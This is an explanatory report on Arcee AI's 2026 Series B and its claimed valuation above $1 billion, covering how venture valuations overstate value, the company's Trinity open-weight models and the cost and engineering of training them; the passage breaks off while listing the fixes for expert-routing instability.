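# Arcee AI's Series B funding round at a valuation above $1 billion

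## The September 2026 funding round and the company

Arcee AI is a San Francisco company of about 30 people that trains large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and lets anyone download them. On 16 September 2026 it announced a Series B at a valuation of more than $1 billion. A Series B is usually a startup's second large round of venture funding, in which investors buy new preferred shares. The lead investors were Vista Equity Partners, a private equity firm that specialises in business software, and the venture firms Cambium Capital and Emergence Capital. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026), a report on the company's announcement, lists six other participants: AI10 Ventures, Hitachi, IAG, Microsoft's venture fund M12, P7 and Wipro.

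Arcee did not disclose how much it raised. The only figure comes from Fortune, which reported the story first. In *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*, Garfinkle (2026) cited an unnamed source who put the amount at $150 million or more. Garfinkle also reported a "pre-money" valuation of $1 billion, meaning the price of the company before the new investment, but did not say who supplied that number. Dina, citing Arcee's announcement, gave the valuation as more than $1 billion, without specifying whether that included the new investment. The two valuations are compatible, since $1 billion plus any new money comes to more than $1 billion.

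The round's nine investors are weaker evidence of new outside interest than they appear, because at least five seem to have owned part of Arcee already. Emergence led the Series A that Arcee AI (2024) announced in July 2024. A year later, *Arcee AI Raises Strategic Round Led by Prosperity7 and M12*, by the chief executive, McQuade (2025), listed Hitachi Ventures and Wipro as backers alongside the two leads. The P7 in the Series B is evidently Prosperity7.

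### What an open-weight model is

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. People in the field mostly use "weights" to mean the same thing. To answer a question, a computer splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. This produces a probability for every token that could come next. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

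Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model predicts text from trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Arcee pretrained its biggest model on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*. A model that has only been pretrained continues a text well but follows instructions unreliably. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, reasoner or specialist. Engineers show it worked examples to imitate, then often let it attempt tasks and adjust the weights according to how well each attempt scored. This stage needs much less computing and can start from a model that somebody else paid to pretrain, which made Arcee's first business possible.

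Arcee's current models are all mixture-of-experts models. Much of such a model consists of parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. VentureBeat's *Arcee aims to reboot U.S. open source AI with new Trinity models* compares this to a call centre with 128 agents, only a few of whom handle any one call. The comparison is imperfect because the router chooses again for every token, and an expert need not correspond to any subject a person would recognise. In Trinity Large, Arcee's biggest model, the router picks 4 of 256 experts, or 1.6%. About 13 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are used to process each token, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. These active parameters make up about 3% of the total, a higher share than the 1.6% of experts, because some parts of the network run for every token.

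This design reduces computation but not memory use, because any expert may be needed next and the machine has to keep all 400 billion parameters available. At one byte each, which matches the 8-bit precision at which Arcee first served the model, the parameters take up 400 gigabytes, more than fits on any single chip of the kind Arcee trained on. Anyone may download Trinity Large, but running it at a useful speed takes a powerful server.

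A model is open-weight if customers can download its weights. Developers of closed models, such as the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights, and customers send their text to the developer's service or a partner's. With an open-weight model, customers can keep both the model and their text on their own machines, alter the weights, and continue using the model if the developer loses interest or goes out of business. "Open-source" properly means more. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*, a Wall Street Journal article, reserves the term for models whose users also get the training code and other data, but few people in the business are this strict. When McQuade told Garfinkle that the United States had "dropped the ball on open source", he was talking about open-weight models.

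### From adapting other firms' models to training its own

Mark McQuade founded Arcee in 2023 with Jacob Solawetz and Brian Benedict. McQuade and Benedict had worked at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and Solawetz at Roboflow, a computer-vision company, according to AI Engineer's *Local Models* (2026). They had no plan to build a foundation model, a general-purpose model pretrained from scratch. Arcee took other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and those of the French company Mistral, and post-trained them for large customers. McQuade named SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, as one of these customers in Tom's Hardware Italia's *C'è vita per l'IA open-source. Lo dice Arcee AI*. Arcee also published MergeKit, a free tool that combines the parameters of several models into one without further training, and sold SuperNova, a 70-billion-parameter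 model that customers ran in their own private cloud accounts.

Lucas Atkins, the chief technology officer, recalled in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that 64 Nvidia H100 chips had been enough for the post-training work. Trinity Large required 2,048 of the newer B300s. That January 2026 interview is the fullest account of the change of direction, but the interviewer, researcher Nathan Lambert, described the Arcee team as friends at the time and became an adviser to the company in June 2026. The details Atkins and his colleagues gave about dates and chips are still useful, though Lambert's own praise of Arcee deserves some skepticism.

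In July 2025 Arcee released AFM-4.5B, its first model pretrained in-house. The model has 4.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 trillion tokens of text prepared with DatologyAI, a startup that selects and cleans training data. Arcee treated it as a test of whether the company could pretrain at all. Atkins told Lambert that Arcee decided to attempt a very large model immediately afterward. *Trinity-Large-Thinking* (Atkins, 2026), a post from April, also puts the decision nine months earlier. In the months after the decision, Arcee spent about $20 million, most of its cash.

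Why it took the risk depends a little on when its executives were asked. In the press interviews of August and September 2026, McQuade's explanation is Meta. The Llama models had been the foundation of American open-weight AI, Meta appeared to be turning away from them, and McQuade saw a gap. Arcee gave three different reasons in December 2025, in Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, and Meta is not among them:

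- On some demanding jobs, further post-training had stopped helping. The failures traced back to abilities that the underlying model lacked.
- Business customers had begun to ask where the underlying model came from, what data went into it and which licences covered it. Arcee could not answer for a model it had not trained.
- The company expected AI products to go on learning from their users, and thought it would need control of the whole training process to build them.

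McQuade told Tom's Hardware Italia something close to the second of these: many of the best open models were Chinese, and American companies distrusted them or could not use them at all. The two explanations are compatible. A company whose business is adapting other people's models needs good ones to adapt, and if Meta stopped providing them, American customers wary of Qwen would have had few alternatives. But the manifesto was written closer to the event, and it describes the problem mostly as one affecting Arcee's own customers. McQuade gave more prominence to the gap in the national market around the time of the fundraising.

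### The Trinity releases

Trinity is Arcee's family of open-weight models, which come in three sizes. The Trinity release dates are from Arcee AI's list of blog posts. The first row shows the trial model that came before these releases.

| Date | Release | Parameters | Active per token | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AFM-4.5B | 4.5 billion | all | Trial run, without experts |
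| 1 December 2025 | Trinity Nano Preview | 6 billion | 1 billion | Experimental chat model |
| 1 December 2025 | Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | Reasoning model |
| 27 January 2026 | Trinity Large (Preview, Base and TrueBase) | 400 billion | 13 billion | Chat model and two unfinished versions |
| 1 April 2026 | Trinity-Large-Thinking | 400 billion | 13 billion | Reasoning model |

Atkins told Lambert that Arcee built Mini, a small model, to find out what goes wrong in training a mixture-of-experts model before starting the large training run. Atkins also said that Arcee built Nano, another small model, because it had spare computing time. Arcee warned users that Nano might be unstable.

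Trinity Large was already in training when Mini and Nano came out, and Arcee had announced that it would have 420 billion parameters and be trained on 20 trillion tokens. The finished model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The parameter count changed because Arcee increased the number of layers without experts from three to six to keep the router stable. With so many experts and so few in use at once, a router can start sending most tokens to the same few experts, leaving the others untrained.

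Arcee released Trinity Large in January in three versions. Preview had light post-training and could hold a conversation. Base was the model at the end of pretraining. TrueBase was a snapshot from the same run after 10 trillion tokens, before Arcee mixed in any examples of instructions and answers, and before it began to reduce the size of the weight adjustments, as developers usually do towards the end of a run. Few companies publish such a snapshot at this scale. Researchers can use it to study what a model has learned from text alone, and VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* suggests that firms in heavily regulated industries could use it to audit a model and do all the post-training themselves.

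A technical report followed on 20 February. In April, Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking, the version it had been aiming for. It starts from the same pretrained model, with two more months of post-training, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Atkins said then that new versions of Nano and Mini would come next, trained partly to imitate the large model, a technique called distillation. In July the company announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research that it is building with the US Department of Energy.

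### The licence

People need a licence to have the right to use a model, even when its weights are public. Arcee released the Trinity models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the licensed work without paying, including for commercial purposes. It also includes a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Anyone who passes the work on need only include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The work comes without a warranty.

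On 29 May 2026 Arcee AI moved the whole Trinity family, including earlier releases, to OpenMDW-1.1, a licence from the Linux Foundation. The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity Nano Preview* now lists the new licence, but many descriptions of Trinity, including the company history on Arcee's own site, still give Apache 2.0. Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* says the reason for the change is that Apache 2.0 was written with code in mind. A model release also contains weights, configuration files, test materials and sometimes data, and a company's lawyers had to work out how a software licence applied to each.

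Little changes for users. They may still inspect the models, post-train them, host them, distil them and sell products built on them, in any field. The earlier version of the licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0*, grants permission to deal in the materials "without restriction" and covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. *For Approval*, the August 2026 request for the Open Source Initiative to recognise version 1.1 as an open-source licence, describes the terms of the two versions as very similar. Anyone who obtained a Trinity model under Apache 2.0 also keeps those rights, because that licence's copyright permission is irrevocable. Neither licence requires a company to pay Arcee, however large the business it builds on Trinity.

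## What a valuation of more than $1 billion means

The Series B investors bought new shares in Arcee, reportedly for $150 million or more. The valuation of more than $1 billion is what the whole company would be worth if every share were worth the price they paid.

Investors and founders usually settle that price by agreeing on a pre-money valuation and dividing it by the number of existing shares. Arcee has not published its share count, so suppose it had 100 million shares before the round. A pre-money valuation of $1 billion, the figure Garfinkle reported, makes each share worth $10. At that price, $150 million buys 15 million new shares. Arcee then has 115 million shares worth $1.15 billion, which is the post-money valuation, or the pre-money valuation plus the new investment. The new investors hold 13% of the shares. Someone who owned 10% of Arcee before the round now owns 8.7%, but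 the stake is still worth $100 million on paper because the company has $150 million more in cash. A different share count would change the share price but not the percentages.

If $1 billion was instead the post-money valuation, the company was worth $850 million before the investment, and the $150 million bought 15% of it. Pure Storage, a data storage company, once raised money on these exact terms, according to *Time Enough for Counting*, a Yale Journal on Regulation essay about the fate of early billion-dollar startups. Garfinkle's report makes 13% the better estimate for Arcee, but it is a minimum because the unnamed source said "at least" $150 million. If the round came to $200 million, the new investors would hold 17% on the pre-money reading and 20% on the post-money reading.

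Companies often don't make clear whether a valuation includes the money being raised. Articul8 AI (2026), a California company that sells AI software to industrial firms, announced in January that a Series B of about $70 million would bring its valuation to over $500 million. In June it described the completed round as having a $500 million pre-money valuation, which implies roughly $570 million afterward. Both statements can be true, but readers of the first could not tell whether the $500 million included the new money.

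### Arcee's earlier rounds

| Announced | Round | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Seed | $5.5 million | Undisclosed |
| July 2024 | Series A | $24 million | Undisclosed |
| July 2025 | Strategic round | Undisclosed, probably about $20 million | Probably $240 million |
| September 2026 | Series B | At least $150 million (unnamed source) | $1 billion pre-money (Fortune) |

The amounts for 2024 are from Arcee AI. When McQuade announced the strategic round a year later, he gave neither an amount nor a valuation. The $240 million valuation comes from the August 2026 Wall Street Journal article in Mint, which reported that Arcee had previously raised a total of $50 million at that valuation. Startups rarely sell shares at the same price in every round, so $240 million is presumably the valuation from the most recent of those earlier rounds.

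The only valuation available for 2024 is an estimate of €87 million to €131 million by the data company Dealroom. It appears in Oficina Nacional de Emprendimiento's *Arcee*, a page in a Spanish government directory of startups. Those figures are four and six times the Series A in euros, so Dealroom probably applied a rule of thumb to the size of the round.

Older reports give a much lower total than $50 million. VentureBeat reported $29.5 million in December 2025, and Forbes Croatia's *Najbolji otvoreni AI modeli dolaze iz Kine. Ovaj startup želi to promijeniti*, a translation of a January 2026 Forbes article, cited $30 million from the database PitchBook. The seed round and the Series A add up to exactly $29.5 million, which leaves nothing for the strategic round. PitchBook's list of investors did include Aramco, M12 and Samsung Next, which all took part in that round (Aramco through Prosperity7),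 so the database evidently had the names but not the undisclosed amount. Subtracting $29.5 million from $50 million suggests that the strategic round raised about $20 million.

Two other figures support the higher total. McQuade told Garfinkle that Arcee had $30 million in the bank when it decided to build its own large models in 2025. A company that had raised only $29.5 million and had been paying about 25 people since 2024 could hardly have had that much left. The Decoder reported that the $20 million Arcee spent on training was about half of the venture capital it had raised. That sum is 40% of $50 million and 68% of $29.5 million, so the report fits the higher total somewhat better.

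If $240 million was a post-money valuation, Arcee's share price rose to about 4.2 times its earlier level in 14 months. This figure is the new pre-money valuation of $1 billion divided by the old post-money valuation. The shares that existed just before the Series B were nearly the same as those that existed after the July 2025 round, so the ratio approximates the change in share price. Dividing the new post-money valuation of $1.15 billion by $240 million gives 4.8, which is too high because it counts the $150 million that investors had just paid in as growth in the value of the business.

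The other readings give smaller increases. If $240 million was pre-money, the strategic round left Arcee at about $260 million and the share price rose by a factor of 3.8. If both $240 million and $1 billion were post-money, it rose by a factor of 3.5. Any shares Arcee set aside for employees between the rounds would lower all of these numbers slightly, since the same valuation would be divided among more shares.

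In January 2026, Arcee was pitching investors on a round of more than $200 million at a valuation above $1 billion, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Forbes Croatia. Eight months later it got the valuation but may have raised less. The reported "at least $150 million" could include $200 million, though a source who knew the round had passed $200 million would probably have said so. If Arcee raised only $150 million, it got at least a quarter less than it wanted but also sold a smaller stake, 13% rather than the 17% to 20% that $200 million would have bought at $1 billion. The price may also have been better than the one it asked for. Forbes Croatia did not say whether the January valuation was pre-money or post-money, and $200 million at $1 billion post-money would have valued the existing company at only $800 million.

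### Preferred shares and what a sale would pay

A post-money valuation is the price of the newest preferred share multiplied by the total number of shares. That total includes founders' and employees' common shares, preferred shares from earlier rounds, and stock options, including those not yet granted. This works for most public companies, whose shares are all alike. In a startup, the newest preferred shares usually carry rights that common shares lack, and investors pay partly for those rights.

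The right that matters most in a sale of the company is the liquidation preference. In *A Founder's Guide to Unicorn Creation*, Bartlett (2015) compares it to the repayment of a loan. Preferred shareholders receive a fixed amount, typically what they paid for their shares (a "1x" preference), before common shareholders receive anything. They can instead convert their preferred shares into common shares and take their percentage of the proceeds, which they will do if it pays more.

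Arcee has not disclosed the terms of its Series B shares. The table assumes that the new investors paid $150 million for 13% and have an ordinary 1x preference, and that Arcee has no debt.

| Sale price | New investors' 13% share | What they would take | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $26 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| $500 million | $65 million | $150 million | $350 million |
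| $1 billion | $130 million | $150 million | $850 million |
| $1.15 billion | $150 million | $150 million | $1 billion |
| $2 billion | $261 million | $261 million | $1.74 billion |

If the company sold for $500 million, less than half its headline value, the new investors would still get all their money back. The other shareholders would divide the remaining $350 million. With the 100 million shares assumed earlier, they would get $3.50 a share, 65% below the $10 that the new investors paid. Investors from the earlier rounds would accept that price, because they had paid about $2.40 or less a share on the same share count. They would not accept the price per share from a $200 million sale. If they also have 1x preferences on the $50 million they invested, they would claim everything left after the new investors were paid, and founders and employees would get nothing.

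Stronger terms would give the new investors more of the $500 million. With a 2x preference, they would get $300 million. With participation, they would take their $150 million first and then 13% of the remainder, about $196 million in all. In an initial public offering (IPO), however, preferred shares usually convert into common shares automatically. If Arcee went public at $500 million and the investors had no special protection, their shares would be worth $65 million.

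Something close to the bad case happened to employees of Good Technology, a mobile security company once valued at $1 billion. BlackBerry bought it for $425 million in 2015. Common shareholders received only about $0.50 a share after payments to preferred shareholders, lenders and the executives who stayed on, according to press accounts and a shareholder lawsuit cited in *Time Enough for Counting*. Employees held options on more than 56 million shares at an average exercise price of $2.23, so most of the options were worthless. Some employees had already exercised theirs and paid tax on the shares when the official value was near its peak.

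### How much headline valuations overstate

*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure the problem. Gornall and Strebulaev studied 135 American "unicorns", venture-backed private companies with a reported valuation above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of shares from the companies' certificates of incorporation and calculated what each class would receive in any given sale, IPO or liquidation.

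For investors who put in an amount I at a post-money valuation P, with ordinary preferred shares and nobody else's preference to consider, the payoff when the company sells for X is:

max{ (I / P) × X, min(I, X) }

The investors get the first term if they convert and the second if they keep the preference. With I at $150 million, P at $1.15 billion and X at $500 million, the terms are $65 million and $150 million, as in the table.

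Nobody knows X in advance, so Gornall and Strebulaev borrowed a method for pricing stock options. They assumed that the company's value moves at random, with a volatility of 90% a year. They also assumed that the exit comes after four years on average and is more likely to be an IPO if the company is worth more. Their estimate of what the whole company is worth today is the starting value at which the new investors' average payoff, discounted to the present, equals what those investors paid.

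Reported valuations were on average 48% above the estimates, for example $1.48 billion for a company estimated to be worth $1 billion. The median overstatement was 37%, and the range was 5% to 187%. Common shares were overstated more, by 56% on average. By these estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

One of the study's made-up examples is quite close to Arcee. A company that has already raised $50 million raises a $100 million Series B at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. With ordinary terms its estimated value is $771 million, so the headline is 30% too high. Gornall and Strebulaev then changed one term at a time:

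| Terms for the new investors | Overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1x preference, equal rank with earlier investors | 30% |
| 1x preference, paid before earlier investors | 36% |
| 1.25x preference | 42% |
| Participation without a cap | 53% |
| Money back guaranteed in an IPO | 56% |
| 2x preference | 94% |

If the 30% overstatement applied to Arcee, a post-money valuation of $1.15 billion would correspond to a value of about $885 million, including the new cash. This is only an illustration. Arcee sold a slightly larger stake than the company in the example, which would reduce the overstatement a little, and any special terms would increase it.

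In 75 of the 135 companies, the latest investors had at least one major protection beyond an ordinary preference. A struggling company can use such protections to report a rising valuation while its real value falls. SpaceX raised money in August 2008, after its third failed rocket launch, by promising the new investors twice their money back in a sale. Its reported valuation rose 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its real value had fallen by 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of trying to mislead anyone.

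Some commentators have suspected that founders routinely get billion-dollar valuations this way. One, cited by Bartlett, pointed as evidence to the many valuations just above $1 billion, like Arcee's. Bartlett doubted that the practice made sense for founders, because he calculated that terms generous enough to win the higher valuation generally cost them more in expected returns than a lower valuation with ordinary terms. He still thought the valuations were unreliable, because even an ordinary 1x preference inflates them, for both unicorns and smaller startups.

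Gornall and Strebulaev's estimates depend on their assumptions. They tried many alternatives, including different volatilities, more debt, and a 25% chance that preferred shareholders lose their rights in a later financing, and the median overstatement stayed between 23% and 48%. But all of these calculations assume that the new investors paid what their own shares were worth. The company is worth less than the estimate if investors in a fashionable industry overpay, and more if they negotiate a price below what their shares are worth.

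Bartlett concluded that venture investors implicitly value a company below the headline figure, even though they usually calculate a price as if they were buying common shares and then get the preference as well. Without the preference, an investor would have to pay a lower price to expect the same return, and Bartlett took that lower price to be the investor's implicit valuation of the company.

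An inflated valuation also does not mean that most shareholders will lose money. *Time Enough for Counting* cites Gornall and Strebulaev's result without disputing it, and follows 32 American companies that were unicorns in January 2014. By the end of 2020, 15 had gone public, 7 had been sold and 4 had ended in insolvency proceedings. Six months after their IPOs, 8 of the 15 public companies were trading above the price their last private investors had paid. Even in the other 7, founders and early employees often did well because they had got their shares so cheaply. The essay concludes that the group as a whole produced large and widely shared gains, but cautions that 32 companies is a small sample and that later unicorns may turn out differently.

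The payments company Square, which is in both studies, was valued at $6 billion in October 2014, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that it was worth $2.2 billion. A year later it went public at $9 a share, 42% less than its last private investors had paid, and those investors received $93 million of extra shares under a guarantee in their contract. First-round investors had paid $0.21 a share, and by February 2021 the price was above $270.

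## What Arcee spent $20 million on

Arcee says it built four models, including the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, for $20 million. Developers and journalists use "training cost" for at least three different sums:

- The final run: the rent for the chips during the one pretraining run that produced the model.
- All the compute: the final run plus failed runs, small test models, post-training and any chip time that went into making training data.
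- The whole programme: all the compute plus salaries, data, storage and whatever else the project needed.

Arcee spent the $20 million on its whole programme. According to its January launch post, which Interconnects quotes, the money paid for four models over six months, including compute, salaries, data, storage and operations. Dina lists nearly the same expenses and applies the figure to Arcee's entire 2025 line-up. But VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking* says Arcee committed $20 million to a single 33-day training run, and The Decoder also attributes the whole sum to one model. The training run probably cost less than $10 million.

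Arcee turned away most customer work while it trained the models, because the same 13 researchers would have had to do both. Even the broadest definition of the $20 million excludes the revenue Arcee gave up.

The four models are almost certainly AFM-4.5B, Trinity Nano, Trinity Mini and Trinity Large. Forbes Croatia reported that the money covered Large and three smaller open models. McQuade said in a December 2025 press release, AAP's *Clarifai Selected Inference Provider for Arcee AI's New Trinity Family*, that Arcee had trained three models in six months. Large was still in training at the time. AFM-4.5B doesn't fit the six-month period perfectly, since it came out in July 2025 and Arcee must have paid for much of it before the period began. But it needed only about a sixth as much computation as Large.

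The $20 million excludes most of the work on Trinity-Large-Thinking, Arcee's April 2026 reasoning model. Arcee published the total in January, before the last two months of post-training, which Atkins said used 1,152 H100 chips. If Arcee rented all of them for 60 days at March's going rate of $2.35 per chip per hour, the additional cost was about $3.9 million.

The $20 million was 67% of the $30 million Arcee had in the bank, within the 65% to 70% that McQuade told Garfinkle he had proposed spending. The "nearly half" in some articles is a share of all the money Arcee had ever raised, some of which it had already spent.

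### The rental bill

Arcee pretrained Trinity Large on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, for 33 days:

2,048 GPUs × 33 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.62 million GPU-hours

Arcee has not disclosed the hourly rate it paid, so any estimate must rely on market prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives one-year contract prices for the older H100. An index cited by the investor Tunguz tracks prices for the B200, which is from the same generation as the B300. Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B300 Pricing* lists cloud companies' public prices for the B300 itself, but only for October 2026.

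| Price used | Per GPU-hour | Cost of 1.62 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | $2.8 million to $3.8 million |
| B200, market index, spring 2026 | $2.31 to $4.95 | $3.7 million to $8.0 million |
| B300, public on-demand prices, October 2026 | $7.10 to $17.80 | $11.5 million to $28.9 million |

Arcee cannot have paid the highest B300 prices, because the total would have exceeded $20 million. Large customers rarely pay list prices. According to SemiAnalysis, most GPU capacity is rented under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. Arcee also rented at a good time. Its run was under way on 1 December 2025, soon after H100 contract prices reached their low, and by the following spring there was hardly any capacity left to rent.

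The B200 range is probably the best guide, though a B300 would rent for somewhat more. At B200 prices, the final run would have cost roughly $4 million to $8 million, or 20% to 40% of the total. Arcee has published no breakdown, so the next table uses assumed prices and salaries to roughly estimate where more of the money could have gone.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of Trinity Large | 1.62 million GPU-hours at $2.31 to $4.95 | $3.7 million to $8.0 million |
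| Failed early runs | Up to 10 extra days on the same chips | Up to $2.4 million |
| Nano and Mini | 920,000 H200-hours at $2 | $1.8 million |
| Making synthetic data | Up to 30 days on 2,048 H100s at $1.70 | Up to $2.5 million |
| Salaries | 13 to 30 people, six months, $300,000 a year each | $2.0 million to $4.5 million |

The total is between $7.5 million and $19 million. It excludes DatologyAI's fees, AFM-4.5B, storage, the post-training of Large, and time when Arcee was paying for chips it could not use. Atkins told Interconnects that the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. So $20 million is believable for the whole programme, but nobody outside Arcee can check the individual costs.

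Arcee, a 30-person company, also had outside help, so $20 million is not quite what the work would have cost it alone. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) credits 7 people at Prime Intellect, which supplied the computing clusters, and 30 at DatologyAI. The first two authors work for Prime Intellect. Arcee presumably paid both companies, but they also benefited from having their names on a prominent model. If they gave Arcee a discount for that reason, another startup would have to pay more for the same help.

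### How much computation the money bought

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. A standard estimate is six FLOP per active parameter per token. The model does one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter when it predicts the next token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic. For Trinity Large:

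6 × 13 billion active parameters × 17 trillion tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Over the 1.62 million GPU-hours, each GPU averaged around 230 trillion FLOP per second. Nvidia lists the B300's peak as roughly 2,250 trillion in the 16-bit number format that Arcee used, so Arcee got about 10% of the theoretical peak. Meta reported about 40% for Llama 3.1, its largest model without experts.

Part of the gap may come from how the days are counted. Atkins said the first ten days of training were unstable, but didn't say whether the 33 days include them. If so, the successful run took 23 days and reached about 14% of peak.

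The B300 was also very new. Atkins said it was the only way to train a model of this size by January, even though much of the software did not yet support it. Sirovatka and colleagues had to search through successive test versions of PyTorch, the standard training software, because early ones did not fully support the chip and later ones ran more slowly on it. A later upgrade made training about 5% faster. Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to run efficiently than ordinary ones, because the chips spend time sending tokens to experts on other chips.

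The six-FLOP rule leaves out attention, the part of a model that compares each token with earlier ones. Given the text lengths and layer sizes in the technical report, attention adds at most about a fifth to the total. The estimate also covers only one run. By the same rule, AFM-4.5B, Nano and Mini together took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a third as much as Large. Failed runs, post-training and generating synthetic data would add more, but Arcee has not published enough to estimate how much.

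### How Arcee kept the bill down

The biggest saving came from using few experts at a time. A model that used all 400 billion parameters for every token would have needed 31 times as much computation. Training it would have taken Arcee's cluster more than eight months, even at the 40% of peak that Meta reached. Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B* reports that Trinity Large uses 1.56% of its experts per token, a smaller share than DeepSeek-V3 (3.13%) or Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (6.25%) but a larger one than Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (0.78%).

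Arcee also restricted attention to the previous 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers, leaving the fourth with access to the whole text. This probably saved little on the main run, because Arcee pretrained on stretches of 8,192 tokens, only twice that limit, where the restriction reduces total computation by 3% or 4%. The benefit is much larger for long documents. At 256,000 tokens, the length Arcee used in a short final stage of pretraining, the restriction removes nearly three quarters of the attention computation. Customers who run the model on long texts get the same benefit.

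Sirovatka and colleagues also chose Muon as the optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the change so that a few directions don't dominate. With Muon, the model learns more from each token and can train on larger batches, the groups of tokens it processes between adjustments. Large batches make it easier to keep 2,048 chips busy. Arcee started with about 100 million tokens per batch and raised that to 134 million after training on 4.9 trillion.

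Using Muon at this scale was a risk. Atkins knew it could produce a good large model because the Chinese company Moonshot had used it for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. But he told Interconnects that nobody had trained a model of that size with both optimizers to compare them.

The smaller models reduced the risk. Arcee had trained AFM-4.5B with AdamW, and used Mini and Nano to try out Muon and mixture-of-experts training. Arcee also learned from them not to move a mixture-of-experts model to a separate, smaller cluster for post-training, so it did the first post-training of Large on the B300s. But the smaller models did not reveal the worst problem. Nano and Mini use 8 of 128 experts, or 6.25%, four times the share in Large. Both had trained smoothly, and Large looked the same for about the first trillion tokens.

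Arcee also economised on post-training. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the company used 20 billion tokens of examples to train the January chat model to follow instructions, about a thousandth of the amount used in pretraining. Sirovatka and colleagues say they spent most of their cluster time on pretraining, and they call the model a preliminary release. The January model's cost was therefore low partly because Arcee postponed some spending until April.

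### Training data written by other models

DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining data and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it with other language models. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were computer code. To generate this data, a model rephrases good existing documents, for example by turning an article into questions and answers, explaining it more like a teacher would, or condensing it.

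The hope is that a model learns more from a trillion such tokens than from a trillion ordinary web tokens, and so needs fewer of them. Arcee has not shown how much this saved. Sirovatka and colleagues point to Trinity's benchmark results, but those also reflect the architecture and the optimizer. Making the data was itself expensive. Arcee reported that the work used 2,048 H100s at its peak.

The data mixture had three phases, with more mathematics and code in the later ones. Arcee kept the phases in the same proportions when it trained on 17 trillion tokens instead of the planned 20 trillion. At the speed of the actual run, using fewer tokens saved about six days.

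### Why the first runs failed

Uneven routing tends to get worse because the experts chosen more often get more training and improve, so the router chooses them even more. In Arcee's first attempts at Large, the load on the experts looked balanced early on, then drifted and suddenly became very uneven, and the model stopped improving. Atkins said this happened after around a trillion tokens, which the cluster could process in about two days, so ten days of trouble would have allowed several attempts.

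Arcee's original method of balancing the load came from DeepSeek. The router gives every expert a score for each token. The program adds a bias to each score and sends the token to the experts with the highest totals. An overloaded expert's bias goes down, so that it wins fewer tokens next time. If n is the number of tokens an expert received in the last batch, n̄ is the average for all experts, and γ is a small fixed step, the rule for its bias b is:

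b ← b + γ × sign(n̄ − n)

The sign function is +1 for an underloaded expert and −1 for an overloaded one, so the bias moves by the same amount whether an expert is 1% or 300% over its share. Even when a bias is almost right, the next step pushes it past the target, and the one after that pushes it back. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this constant jitter made training unstable, and that it got worse with more experts.

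Their replacement is called Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates, or SMEBU. It uses the tanh function, which is close to its input for small numbers and levels off at +1 and −1 for large ones:

Δ = λ × tanh(κ × (n̄ − n) / n̄)

m ← β × m + (1 − β) × Δ

b ← b + m

The first line makes the correction roughly proportional to the imbalance, up to a maximum of λ. Before the second line, the program subtracts the average correction across all experts. The second line then averages the result with earlier corrections, so that random variation between batches partly cancels out. Arcee set λ to 0.0005, κ to 2 and β to 0.5.

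Suppose an expert receives 10% more tokens than average. In Arcee's larger batches, the average expert in a layer received about 2.1 million tokens, so this one would receive about 2.3 million. Assume also that the average correction and the starting value of m are both zero.

1. The relative imbalance is (n̄ − n) / n̄ = −0.1.
2. Multiplying by κ gives −0.2, and tanh(−0.2) is about −0.197.
3. Multiplying by λ gives a correction of about −0.000099.
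4. Averaging with the earlier value of zero halves it, so the bias falls by about 0.000049.

With the same maximum step, the old rule would have lowered the bias by 0.0005, ten times as much. If the expert were only 1% over, the old rule would still subtract 0.0005, but SMEBU would subtract about 0.000005. For an expert at four times its share, the correction before averaging would be almost exactly 0.0005 under both rules. Arcee limits the correction because the uncapped versions it tried, which grew with the imbalance, balanced the load quickly at first but led to instability later.

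It is not clear that SMEBU saved the run. Arcee first tried a few smaller remedies, such as a lower learning rate, which helped only for a while. Short of time, it then made six changes at once:

- It replaced the fixed-step rule with SMEBU, which it had tested only briefly and at very small scale.
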